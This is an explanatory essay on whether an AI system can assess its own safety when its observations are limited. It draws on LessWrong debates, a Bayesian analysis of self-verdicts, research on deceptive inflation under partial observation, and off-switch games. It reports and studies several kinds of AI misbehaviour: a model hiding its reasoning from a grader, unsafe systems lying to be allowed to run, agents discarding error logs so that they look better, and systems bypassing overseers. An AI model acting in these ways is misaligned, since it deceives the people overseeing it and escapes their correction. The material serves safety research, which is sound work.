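# Can an AI Evaluator Judge Its Own Trustworthiness When Its Observations Are Limited?

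## The question and the terms it needs

In AI safety, self-assessment means having an AI system judge whether it, or a copy of it, is safe to run. The system rarely sees everything the judgment depends on. It may lack facts about the world, its own workings or its own situation. Writers on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and on the blog that preceded it debated the idea between 2008 and 2012, when no AI system was capable enough for its answer to be useful. Self-assessment became practical once developers used language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it) to grade both other models' work and their own.

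Suppose a laboratory has built a system to run a region's electricity grid. For now the system runs on computers with no link to the outside world. It has the plans of the grid, the record of its training and a copy of its code, and it can print one line of text. The engineers ask it whether they should connect it to the grid and leave it running permanently. If it prints "yes", they will.

The laboratory is the designer, the grid system is the system judged, and the evaluator is the person or AI that gives the verdict. In most engineering the evaluator and the thing judged are separate, but in the grid case they are the same, so the fault that the engineers hope to find may affect the answer they get. If training rewarded the system for the total power it delivered and gave no extra weight to hospitals, it will cut off a hospital to keep a factory going. Asked whether it is safe, it will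 add up the power delivered and answer "yes". A human inspector also makes mistakes, but is unlikely to make this one for this reason. The system may also gain from a favourable verdict, if it has aims that it can pursue only while it runs. However, it may have information about itself that no inspector has had the time or the means to find out.

The *System Card* (2026) for Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos Preview describes a real decision much like this one. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, and for the first time Anthropic held a model back from wide internal use for a 24-hour alignment review, to get some assurance that it would not damage internal infrastructure. The model passed, and wide internal use began on 24 February. Anthropic was both designer and evaluator, which is a weaker overlap than in the grid case but still not harmless. The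 card also describes a few problematic actions by early internal versions of the model, though Anthropic considers it the company's best aligned model to date by nearly every measure it has.

An evaluator checks whether an AI is "friendly", an older word for nearly what people now call "safe" or "aligned". Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design study, defined Friendliness as the actions, behaviours and outcomes that a human would regard as benevolent. He used "Friendly AI" both for an AI designed to be friendly and for one that currently is. An AI designed to be friendly may not be, which is why an evaluator is needed. A "failure of Friendliness" was his term for a mistake that leads an otherwise friendly AI into an unfriendly act, perhaps because its highest goals contain an error or because it has misunderstood external reality.

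### What the evaluator does not see

An observation is what the evaluator receives about the true state of affairs. Several different states can produce the same observation. An evaluator that has only last spring's grid plans can't tell whether a utility has since rewired a substation, so it will treat the two possible grids alike. A verdict therefore depends on what the evaluator has seen as well as on the system itself. In its assessment of the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low" rather than "very low" because it was more uncertain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. It had already discussed this reason in its Risk Report of August 2026. The disclosures added to what the evaluator had seen, but whatever caused the behaviour was already there.

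The missing facts may be about the world. The grid system has never handled a storm, a broken sensor or an operator who types the wrong number. To judge whether it is safe, it has to predict what it would do in those conditions and what would happen as a result. Those results depend on the world outside the system, so it could not predict them from its code alone, even if it knew that code perfectly.

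The system may also be unable to tell how it works, even if it can read its own code. In Yudkowsky's example, a program turns on the heating when the temperature reaches 72 degrees and the air conditioning when it reaches 74. Its target is in effect 73, but that number may appear nowhere in the code. Another program stores 73 as its target and looks it up. This program can report the target, and a programmer can easily change it, but the program may still have no information about how it holds the temperature there. Yudkowsky calls stored, readable knowledge declarative, and knowledge that exists only in what the code does procedural. The grid system's disregard for hospitals could be procedural, since the system could neglect hospitals without any line of its code mentioning them.

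Finally, the system may not know that it is the one being judged. The engineers could give it a file marked "candidate 7" and ask whether candidate 7 is safe, without mentioning that the file holds its own code. The system might then fully understand the code and the grid without knowing that it is candidate 7. An engineer might withhold that fact on purpose, and a commenter in 2008 proposed that an AI could judge a piece of code before learning that the code was its own.

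A system may also be unsure whether a question is a test or a real decision, which is a different uncertainty from not knowing whose code it is reading. The technology site All Things How reported that when Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test-awareness in its model Claude Opus 4.7, deceptive behaviour rose by more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic had not fully resolved the finding before releasing the model.

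### How a verdict goes wrong

Noise is random error. If we ask the grid system the same question several times, it may weigh the same records a little differently each time, sometimes too harshly and sometimes too kindly. Bias is error in a consistent direction, and it can occur without any intent to deceive. It may lie in the evaluator's reasoning, as when it always underestimates rare storms, or in its aims, as when it prioritizes the amount of power delivered and gives very little weight to who goes without.

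Repetition cures noise and leaves bias where it was. Let the verdict be a safety score, and write each score as

x = t + b + e

where t is the true value, b the bias and e the noise, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. The average of n independent scores is t + b plus a leftover noise term whose standard deviation is σ/√n. The noise term shrinks as n grows, but b does not contain n and stays as it is. If the true score is 4 out of 10, the bias is +2 and σ is 1.5, then a hundred scores will give an average very close to 6, with a leftover error of about 0.15. The engineers will have a precise figure for the wrong quantity.

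The effect can be worse with yes-or-no verdicts. If an evaluator is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of eleven answers will be right about 92% of the time. But if a bias lowers its accuracy on some question to 30%, the majority will be right only about 8% of the time, and asking repeatedly will make the wrong answer look more certain.

Averaging reduces errors only to the extent that they are independent. Eleven runs of one model involve eleven sets of random choices, but they share the same training data and the same plans. A misprint in the plans affects every run, so it acts as a bias that averaging cannot remove. People can partly remedy this problem by checking each other's thinking. Yudkowsky observed that rationalisation can protect human errors, and that an outside mind is less likely to fall for the rationalisation. That is a reason to use a different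 evaluator rather than more runs of the same one.

Developers can measure some biases directly. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of that part of the card, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 favoured such transcripts by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The smaller model Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, and Sonnet 4.6 fell in between. These results are encouraging, but the test isolates the effect of a label. A model could be fair about labels and still misjudge its own safety for other reasons, including the kind in the hospital case.

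A deliberate lie differs from both noise and bias because the evaluator reaches a correct conclusion and reports another. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a LessWrong post of December 2010, describes an extreme version in which a genie far more intelligent than all human scientists and engineers together is hostile to humanity and can reach the world only by sending messages through a filter. The genie's reasoning and information are sound, but it can misreport what it concludes. Asking repeatedly doesn't help, because the genie can send the same lie every time or vary its answers so that they resemble honest noise.

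Milder concealment has occurred in real training. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a training episode in which the model reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from a grader but left that reasoning out of its scratchpad, where it writes down its working. Anthropic says that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions and that the final model is much improved, but it does not claim that deceptive behaviour has disappeared entirely. The episode means that an evaluator's written reasons may be incomplete in a way that averaging cannot reveal, though one episode is not enough to show that a model is a genie.

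### Safe, reliable and honest

"Safe", "reliable" and "honest" are easy to confuse. A system is safe if running it does not seriously harm people. It is reliable as a judge if its verdicts are usually right, and honest if it reports what it has concluded. The grid system that overlooks hospitals is honest because it reports the conclusion it reached, but it is neither reliable on this question nor safe.

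The same distinction applies when people do the judging. In April 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. It also argued that if the model had been coherently misaligned, meaning that it consistently pursued aims its developers did not intend, the assessment would probably have caught it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, treats this second claim separately, as the "reliability of the assessment". Its discussion includes the view that models at the level of Mythos are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on priors, meaning before anyone looks at the assessment. If so, a model could be safe enough to deploy even though the assessment was too weak to show it. An engineer learns little from a weak judge's verdict that a system is safe, even when the verdict is correct.

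### Two answers

The engineers could ask the system itself. If it can judge the question better than they can, overruling it with their own guess makes the decision worse. This reasoning led to a 2012 proposal to build the question "Should I run?" into the AI, made in the discussion under *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a LessWrong post on strategy. A developer can also ask a close relative of the system. All Things How reported that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment section for Opus 4.7 to review. Mythos Preview pointed to time pressure, open questions about test-awareness and a thinner record of internal use than for some earlier releases, and Anthropic broadly agreed. These criticisms are useful, and a person can check them. A bare "yes" from the grid system gives the engineers nothing to check, so it is useful only to the extent that they already trust the system's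 judgment.

The rival answer is design verification, which means proving from the way a system is built that it has a stated property. A programmer can show from the source code of a suitable chess program that it will only ever make legal moves, without knowing which move it will make next. The proof does not rely on anything the program reports about itself. The idea extends even to systems that nobody trusts. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano (2010) imagined sealing a hostile AI behind encryption until it produced a successor that passed an automatic check of friendliness. The rules of chess define "legal move" exactly, but for the grid system, somebody would first have to define "safe", hospitals included, precisely enough for a proof to use.

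## What a system's verdict on itself is worth as evidence

### The "Should I run?" exchange

In 2012, Vladimir Nesov proposed building the question "Should I run?" into the AI, in the comments on *AI Risk and Opportunity*. The exchange began when another commenter, XiXiDu, argued that an almost friendly AI could do more harm than one with no interest in people. It would keep people alive but might badly mishandle something they need, for example by ignoring boredom. On this view, it would be safer not to attempt a friendly AI at all. Another participant replied that XiXiDu was already relying on somebody's ability to judge whether such arguments are correct, and asked whether people could design an intelligence that judged them more reliably.

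Nesov's case starts from the fact that designers make mistakes. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a LessWrong post about the strategy of the Singularity Institute (an organisation that worked towards friendly AI), argues that programmers will make compromises and errors even when they implement a design that is provably friendly on paper. The proof then doesn't cover the program that actually runs, which still needs other protections. Engineers who decide to switch a system on may therefore be wrong about it. The AI may be able to judge the question better than they can, and Nesov argued that if so, they should use its judgment instead of their own.

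He compared the decision whether to run a friendly AI with the moral questions that the AI would face once it was running. Its designers would let the AI work out the answers to those questions instead of hard-coding them, because they would expect it to do this better than they could. If they refuse to run the AI, they have in effect hard-coded the answer "no" to one question that they could also have left to the AI.

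The argument depends on Nesov's bracketed condition that the designers must be able to expect more reliable answers from the AI than from themselves. Intelligence alone does not satisfy this condition, because a system can predict what people would call safe without aiming to answer by that standard. The grid system, for example, might predict every hospital blackout correctly and still answer "yes". The comparison with moral questions is also weaker than it looks. Designers can sensibly leave moral questions to an AI if they have reason to think its values are sound, but when they ask whether to run it, much of what they want to know is whether its values are sound. Engineers who wrongly refuse to connect the grid system can reconsider next month, but if they wrongly connect it, they may not be able to undo the damage.

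The main objection, from a commenter called steven0461, was that if the designers botched the AI, they probably also botched its ability to decide whether it should run. Nesov agreed, but pointed out that even a check that tosses a coin has a 50% chance of being right. He wrote that what matters is "calibration", meaning how much people should trust a check compared with having no check, given what they know about the design.

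Nesov and steven0461 could both be right. A faulty system can be a poor judge of itself and still be right often enough for its answer to be useful. How useful the answer is depends on how often an unsafe system would say "yes".

### How much a "yes" should change the engineers' minds

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest to use with odds. The odds that a system is safe are the probability that it is safe divided by the probability that it is not, so a probability of 0.7 corresponds to odds of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. The rule is then

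odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a "yes" is the probability that a safe system says "yes" divided by the probability that an unsafe one does. If the ratio is 1, the verdict doesn't change the odds that the system is safe. Dividing those odds by one plus the odds gives the probability that it is safe.

Suppose the engineers have inspected the grid system and put the chance that it is safe at 0.7. Suppose also that a safe system answers "yes" with probability 0.95, since it will occasionally judge itself too strictly. The engineers still need the probability that an unsafe system answers "yes", which depends on what is wrong with it.

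The fault may be independent of the system's judgment. A programmer might have made a mistake in the code that opens the circuit breakers, while the part of the system that reviews code usually finds such mistakes. If such an unsafe system answers "yes" with probability 0.3, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.3, or about 3.17. A "yes" then raises the odds that the system is safe from 2.33 to 7.39, and the probability from 0.7 to 0.88.

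A shared fault is a single defect that makes a system unsafe and also makes it judge itself safe, such as the grid system's disregard for hospitals. The possibility of a shared fault is the strongest form of steven0461's objection. If a system with such a fault answers "yes" with probability 0.9, the likelihood ratio is only 1.06, and a "yes" raises the engineers' probability that the system is safe from 0.7 to 0.71.

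An unsafe system may also detect that it is unsafe and aim to run anyway, in which case it will always answer "yes". A "yes" is then very weak evidence against safety, because only safe systems ever answer "no". The likelihood ratio is 0.95, and the probability that the system is safe falls to 0.69.

| What is wrong with an unsafe system | Chance that it says "yes" | Chance of safety after "yes" | Chance of safety after "no" |
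|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fault | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Shared fault | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Strategic answer | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |

The meaning of a "no" varies even more. If the fault is independent, a "no" is a serious warning. If the fault is shared, a system that says "no" is still slightly more likely to be safe than unsafe. If every unsafe system lies, only safe systems ever say "no", so engineers who scrap systems for saying it will scrap only safe ones.

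In practice the engineers do not know which row of the table applies. If they consider the three kinds of fault equally likely, an unsafe system answers "yes" with an average probability of 0.73. A "yes" then raises the probability that the system is safe from 0.7 to 0.75, and a "no" lowers it to 0.30. Strategic systems make up a third of unsafe systems before the question but about 45% of those that answer "yes", while the share with an independent fault falls from a third to 14%. Asking the same question again would therefore miss most of the unsafe systems that passed the first time.

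These probabilities are invented for the example, and real ones are hard to get. Estimating how often unsafe systems answer "yes" requires a collection of systems already known to be unsafe, and experiments on whether language models report their own faults are only a start. The engineers could reasonably disagree about whether unsafe systems answer "yes" 30% or 90% of the time, and that disagreement matters far more than whether safe systems do so 95% or 99% of the time.

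### The coin toss

Nesov's coin gives "yes" with probability 0.5 whether the system is safe or not. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so its answer provides no evidence, and the engineers' probability that the system is safe stays at 0.7. The coin is right half the time, but that doesn't make it informative. A program that always printed "yes" would be right 70% of the time in this example and would be just as uninformative.

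A coin toss can still reduce how many systems run if the engineers treat a "no" as a veto. Of a thousand systems like this one, 700 are safe and 300 are not. With the veto, 350 safe systems and 150 unsafe ones run. This halves the harm, which supports Nesov's claim that even a poor check could lower the risk, but it also halves the benefit. The engineers could get the same result by discarding every second system without examining it.

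Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how large the loss from running an unsafe system is compared with the gain from running a safe one. The table below counts each safe system that runs as a gain of 1, and each unsafe system that runs as a loss of either 2 or 5.

| Rule for a thousand systems | Safe systems that run | Unsafe systems that run | Net result if harm is 2 | Net result if harm is 5 |
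|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run them all | 700 | 300 | 100 | −800 |
| Veto by coin toss | 350 | 150 | 50 | −400 |
| Veto by self-assessment, strategic answers | 665 | 300 | 65 | −835 |
| Veto by self-assessment, shared faults | 665 | 270 | 125 | −685 |
| Veto by self-assessment, independent faults | 665 | 90 | 485 | 215 |
| Run none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deciding by coin flip never beats both running every system and running none. If running them all would be beneficial on average, the coin flip loses half the gain, and if it would be harmful, running none avoids the whole loss. Self-assessment by systems with shared faults does slightly better than no check when the harm is 2. When the harm is 5, it is better to keep those systems off regardless of their self-assessments, and only systems with independent faults give answers reliable enough to justify running some of them.

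The requirement is much stricter when the possible harm is catastrophic. If an unsafe system would do a hundred times as much harm as a safe one would do good, the engineers need odds better than 100 to 1 that the system is safe before they run it. Starting from odds of 7 to 3, they would need a likelihood ratio of about 43, so an unsafe system could output "yes" no more than about 2% of the time. It would be hard to show that any self-assessment is that good.

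Nesov went further than a veto. He proposed that a sufficiently good check should replace human judgment, so that the AI could also overrule a human "no". If the engineers would have kept all thousand systems off, letting a coin flip decide instead would start 150 unsafe ones. With only a veto, even a system that always lies cannot start an unsafe system that the engineers would have kept off, provided they do not lower their standards because the check exists.

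### Why a costless "yes" carries little information

The grid system faces no penalty for printing "yes", even if the answer is false. Economists call this kind of message cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed an adviser who knows the facts and a decision-maker who does not. The adviser can send any message without penalty, and the decision-maker cannot verify it. Crawford and Sobel showed that the message can convey less as their interests diverge.

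A simple case of their model applies to the grid. The engineers choose what share of the grid, from 0 to 1, to hand over to the system. The right share is t, the system's true trustworthiness, and the engineers want to hand over exactly that much. The system wants them to hand over t + b, where b is a bias in its aims. The system knows t, while the engineers consider every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Both sides know b, and each does worse the further the actual share is from the one it wants.

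If b = 0.1, a system with t = 0.5 prefers a share of 0.6. If the engineers believed exact reports, it would report 0.6 and get that share. The engineers would expect this and subtract 0.1, the system would then add more, and exact reports would soon carry no information. A rougher report can still be credible. Suppose the system reports only whether t is below or above 0.3. The engineers hand over 0.15 if it reports "below" and 0.65 if it reports "above", which are the midpoints of the two ranges. A system with t = 0.3 prefers 0.4, halfway between the two offers, so it is indifferent between the reports. A system with a lower t gets closer to its preferred share by reporting "below", and one with a higher t by reporting "above". The engineers can therefore believe the report, but they learn only which of the two ranges t is in.

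In general, the dividing line is at 0.5 − 2b. As b grows, the line moves towards zero and the "below" range shrinks, disappearing once b reaches 0.25. The engineers then learn nothing from the report. The system still knows t perfectly, so making it more intelligent would not help. An unsafe system that wants to run whatever the consequences is an extreme case, and its "yes" is the strategic answer in the first table. Engineers dealing with a real AI would be worse off than the decision-maker in the model because they would not know b.

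Commenters in *Imposing FAI*, a LessWrong discussion, expected an unfriendly AI to convince people first that it was friendly, and then that another unfriendly AI was "almost ready" somewhere else. An AI that managed the second might not need the first, since it could present itself as the less dangerous of the two. Unlike a false assurance of safety, the claim about a rival gives engineers no reason to think the system is safer. But it makes rejecting the system look riskier, so they may accept a probability of safety that they would otherwise have considered too low. Engineers should ask for evidence of the rival from a source other than the AI that benefits from the claim.

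A statement is worth more when people can check it, as they could with Mythos Preview's criticisms of the Opus 4.7 alignment draft. If a system says "no" when asked whether it is trustworthy, that answer deserves some weight even when nobody can check it, because a system lying so that it would be allowed to run would not say "no". The answer may still be a mistake by a safe system, as the first table shows.

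People can also say they are trustworthy whether or not they are, and Nesov's argument compares the AI with people. In the same discussion, XiXiDu said that the researchers at the Singularity Institute seemed very nice in videos, and asked whether that was enough to trust them with the future. lukeprog, who wrote the post, answered "Hell no" and called it an open problem how to be sure of a development team's altruism. Developers who stand to profit from a release have their own reasons to say "yes". These problems make human judgment a less secure standard of comparison, but they don't make the AI's answer more informative.

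### Adding a second AI as judge

If one defect can spoil both the system and its verdict on itself, the engineers could ask a different AI. steven0461 had at first understood Nesov's idea in roughly this way, as a separate machine that would decide only whether the risk of a botched friendly AI was worth taking. He asked whether such a machine would really be much harder to botch. Another commenter, John Maxwell, thought that because this machine would not try to work out what people value, it might at least avoid the outcome XiXiDu feared most, in which an AI gets those values almost right and leaves people alive in misery.

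This is a fair point about a machine that only gives verdicts, but such a machine still has to recognise a bad outcome. A judge for the grid system must rank a hospital above a factory making garden chairs, and its designers have to build that ranking in. If they left hospitals out of the grid system because they never thought of them, they may leave them out of the judge as well.

If only an equally capable AI can assess an AI, every judge needs another judge, and the chain never ends. Letting the last judge assess itself would end the chain but bring back the original problem, because an instrument checked against itself will agree with itself whether or not it is accurate.

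A chain of judges could end the regress, but small chances of error at each step would add up. People would assess an AI slightly more capable than they are, that AI would assess a slightly more capable one, and so on up to the system in question. Suppose, crudely, that capability is a single number and that each judge can be 90% as capable as the system it judges. Reaching a system ten times as capable as a person would then take about 22 steps. If errors are independent and each step is sound with probability 0.99, all 22 are sound with probability 0.80. If each step is sound with probability 0.95, that figure falls to 0.32.

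A judge can sometimes be weaker than the system it judges, which makes the regress less severe. An engineer who would never have found a bug may still be able to confirm it once someone points it out. Two AIs could therefore criticise each other's reasoning while people, who trust neither, check the criticisms. This works to the extent that a false argument is easier to expose than to defend. That is probably true for a fault in the grid code, but if the AIs disagree about how the system would behave in ten years, a person may have no way to tell which has the better argument.

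How much the second AI adds depends on whether its mistakes overlap with the first one's. Suppose the grid systems have shared faults, so that 270 of the 300 unsafe ones in every thousand pass their own assessment. If the second AI passes 95% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones, and its mistakes are independent of theirs, it will pass 81 of those 270. A system with both approvals then has a 0.89 chance of being safe, compared with 0.88 for a system with only the second AI's approval. The system's own approval adds about half a percentage point before rounding.

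Now suppose the second judge is a copy of the first. It passes the same 270 unsafe systems, so the chance that a passed system is safe stays at 0.71 however many copies the engineers consult. Most real judges will fall between a copy and a fully independent judge. Two models from one developer, for example, may have learned from much of the same data and from graders who miss the same problems. The engineers should therefore ask how often the second judge also passes unsafe systems that the first has passed, since a judge with a good overall record can still do badly on those cases.

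A different judge also needs to have no interest in a favourable answer. Two AIs that each have an interest in being switched on could approve each other, and their agreement would then be no better as evidence than a single "yes". Even a disinterested judge with entirely different training can repeat the system's mistake if both rely on last spring's plans of the grid.

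## What limited observation hides, and who should then decide

### Different states that look the same

Even a more intelligent evaluator could not tell from last spring's grid plans whether a utility has since rewired a substation, because the plans are the same either way. Let s be the true state of affairs, and let O(s) be the observation the evaluator receives in that state. The evaluator bases its verdict V on the observation alone, so its verdict in state s is V(O(s)). If two states s₁ and s₂ produce the same observation, so that O(s₁) = O(s₂), then V(O(s₁)) = V(O(s₂)). An evaluator that reasons partly at random may give different verdicts on different occasions, but each verdict is as probable in s₁ as in s₂. In either case, the verdict provides no evidence about which of the two states is the true one.

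Most observations narrow the possibilities without settling the question. Suppose the grid system runs a repair routine every night and writes a log. The routine succeeds with probability 0.6, and half of all failures leave a clean log, with no error messages. In a hundred nights, there will be about 60 successes, 20 failures with an error in the log and 20 failures with a clean log. Of the 80 clean logs, 60 come from successes, so the probability of success given a clean log is 0.75. An evaluator who thinks that every failure leaves an error in the log will treat a clean log as proof of success.

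Neither evaluator can tell which 20 of the clean logs hide a failure, but they will give different advice. If the engineers gain 1 by relying on a successful repair and lose 5 by relying on a failed one, relying on a clean log is worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.5 on average. The evaluator that accounts for the hidden failures will therefore advise them to inspect the substation first, while the naive evaluator, which expects a gain of 1, will advise them to rely on the log.

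Reading more logs won't correct the naive evaluator. Because 80% of them are clean, it will become more confident that the routine succeeds 80% of the time. To correct it, somebody has to visit a sample of the substations with clean logs.

### What training on appearances rewards

The naive evaluator's mistake does more damage if developers use its scores to train the system. The evaluator gives the repair routine an average score of 0.8. If the system learns to suppress every error message, the score rises to 1 although the repairs are no better. The score is still 1 even if suppressing the messages spoils some repairs and the success rate drops to 0.5, so training will favour the worse version.

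Lang, Foote and colleagues analysed this problem for human evaluators in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of a system's outputs and developers train the system to produce more of what people prefer. In their model, the system sees the full state and the evaluator sees only part of it. The evaluator forms beliefs about the rest and tends to prefer the run with the higher expected value under those beliefs.

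Each run then has a true value and an apparent value. If the apparent value is higher, the difference is the overestimation error, and if it is lower, the difference is the underestimation error. Lang and colleagues defined two faults by comparing a trained system with a reference system:

- Deceptive inflation: the trained system has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent value.
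- Overjustification: the trained system has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true value.

Overjustification can do harm even though it makes the evaluator better informed. In the paper's example, a doctoral student has one hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it describing last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

They proved that at least one of the faults must appear if training produces a system that looks best but is not, and the truly best system does not look best. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation. On average, apparent value equals true value plus overestimation minus underestimation. The trained system has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best system, so its overestimation minus underestimation must be larger. It must therefore have more overestimation than the best system,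 which is deceptive inflation, less underestimation, which is overjustification, or both. The proof does not require the system to intend to mislead anyone.

In one example, an AI agent installs software while the evaluator sees only a log. The agent first installs the drivers for a graphics card and then tries to install CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on the card. If the agent discards error messages, a failed CUDA installation leaves the same log as no attempt. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point, installing CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. Suppose that hiding a failure subtracts 1 more, that the CUDA installation succeeds half the time, and that an evaluator who sees only the message about the drivers thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure.

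| What the agent does | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and discards any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Discarding errors looks best because the evaluator scores a suspected failure higher (−2) than an admitted one (−4). Honest logging would look better only if the evaluator assigned a probability above 83% to a missing message meaning a hidden failure.

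An evaluator can also be too suspicious. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure will score that choice at −4.4. Trying CUDA with full logging scores −2.5, which is also its true value, so training will favour an attempt that fails 90% of the time, a problem called overjustification.

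In a second example, a successful installation of NumPy, a library for numerical computing, produces no message unless the agent asks for a long log, which the evaluator dislikes reading. The agent learns to skip the installation if the evaluator readily assumes success, and to produce the long log if the evaluator doubts it. Lang and colleagues also trained agents on both tasks with simulated evaluators. In the CUDA example, the agent's behaviour changed where the theory predicted. In the NumPy example, it did so with four exceptions.

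### What remains unknown when the beliefs are known

Developers could try to correct for the evaluator's limited view. If they know the evaluator mistook a hidden failure for a decision to stop, they can treat its score as a rating of that decision rather than of the failure. Lang and colleagues asked how much this correction would reveal about the evaluator's values, given unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs.

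Their theorem is that the comparisons determine the value of each run up to an added constant and a remaining "ambiguity". The constant is harmless because it raises every run equally. The ambiguity consists of changes to the values that cancel out under the evaluator's beliefs, written ker B ∩ im Γ. The matrix B turns the values of runs into the values that the evaluator expects after each observation, and im Γ contains every set of run values that could arise from rewards for individual states. A change that is in both ker B and im Γ would not affect the evaluator's choices.

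The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent arranged to discard errors. If the evaluator considers the two kinds of success equally likely, its choices reveal only their average value, which is 11. Each could be worth 11, or success with honest logging could be worth 1 and success with discarded errors 21. A learner that inferred the second pair would discard errors even if its model of the evaluator were perfect. The NumPy example has no remaining ambiguity, so the comparisons determine the values.

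Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small cases. Ordinary training failed in all four, while training with the correct belief model found the best behaviour in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because ambiguity remained in that case too. They also proved that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the inferred values.

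People do not hold beliefs about every detail of a complex system, so an exact model of their beliefs is unrealistic. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In an early experiment by other researchers, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it. If developers know the evaluators believed this, they can treat the evaluators' praise as praise for grasping.

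In this model, the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all observations linearly span every combination of features that can occur. Suppose an evaluator of the grid system always believes that high output and powered hospitals go together. Its scores then reveal only the combined value of the two. To separate them, developers have to show it a case in which it believes that output was high but the hospitals had no power. Lang and Forré also relaxed the requirement for an exact model, so that any model that can represent everything the true one can is enough. They proposed that later experiments try building such a model from large pretrained AI models.

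The argument about indistinguishable states applies to any evaluator, including an AI. The theorem about the two faults applies to any evaluator whose preferences follow its expected values, provided that developers train the system on the evaluator's verdicts. Even an AI that can read a million-line log, which no person would finish, can't read a message that nobody recorded. An AI's beliefs may be easier to measure than a person's, since developers can run it on thousands of logs whose true outcomes they know.

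Self-assessment differs from the model in two ways. First, the system may have its own record of what it did. The evaluator can then see failures that the engineers can't, and the engineers have to worry that it is biased or dishonest rather than uninformed. Second, Lang and colleagues assumed that observations depend only on the state, and they left out systems that tell people how well they have done, which is what a self-assessment does.

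### Deferring to an overseer who can err

The grid system and the engineers may each know something the other does not. Suppose the system has a plan for rerouting power, and it can either carry out the plan or wait and let a human overseer switch it off. An AI that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to prevent that, because it usually can't achieve the goal once it is off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an AI that wants what the human wants but is uncertain what that is. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide. If the human always stops bad plans and allows good ones, letting the human decide is never worse than the other two options, and it is better than both if the plan could be either good or bad. If the human switches it off, the AI learns that the plan was bad.

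A simple version shows what happens when the overseer can err. Let the plan be good with probability p, in which case it is worth +1, and otherwise let it be bad and worth −1. The overseer makes the wrong decision with probability e, and a stopped plan is worth 0. Then

value of acting = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

value of deferring = p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e

Deferring beats acting when the overseer's error rate, e, is below the probability that the plan is bad, 1 − p. With p = 0.8, acting is worth 0.6. Deferring is worth 0.7 if the overseer errs 10% of the time, but only 0.5 if it errs 30%. Deferring must also beat switching off, which requires e to be below p.

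Incomplete oversight can still be useful. If 60% of plans are good, and a good plan is worth 1 and a bad one −1, then acting without asking is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Deferring to an overseer who approves all the good plans but notices only half of the bad ones is worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgment is poor. They also assumed that an overseer errs less often when more is at stake, so a fixed error rate e would overstate the overseer's errors on major decisions and understate them on trivial ones.

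The formula also shows how a biased self-assessment can lead the system to bypass oversight. Suppose the system always believes that p is 0.95, while the overseer errs 10% of the time. The system expects 0.90 from acting and 0.85 from deferring, so it acts. The table shows the actual value of this choice.

| True chance that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Effect of acting instead of deferring |
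|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.20 | −0.60 |

The system bypasses the overseer in every row, and the loss is greatest where its plans are worst. The grid system's disregard for hospitals would have this effect, because the same fault produces both the bad plan and the system's confidence in it. A system that overestimates how often people err would make a similar mistake even if its value for p were correct.

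Designers could instead make the system very unsure of itself. A system that always took p to be 0.5 would defer to any overseer who was right more than half the time, but it would lose value whenever it knew better, as in the top row. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that, in their own model, a system creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that excessive doubt loses more value as the number of options grows. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for a system that estimates human preferences with a machine-learning model. If the human is not fully rational, the system must be uncertain to leave its off switch alone, though uncertainty is not sufficient. In the simple version above, a system that is certain its plan is good will act unless the overseer never errs.

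### When each side sees something different

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption, so the AI and the human each see only part of the state. The AI sometimes does best by acting without asking, even though the human is rational and shares its aims.

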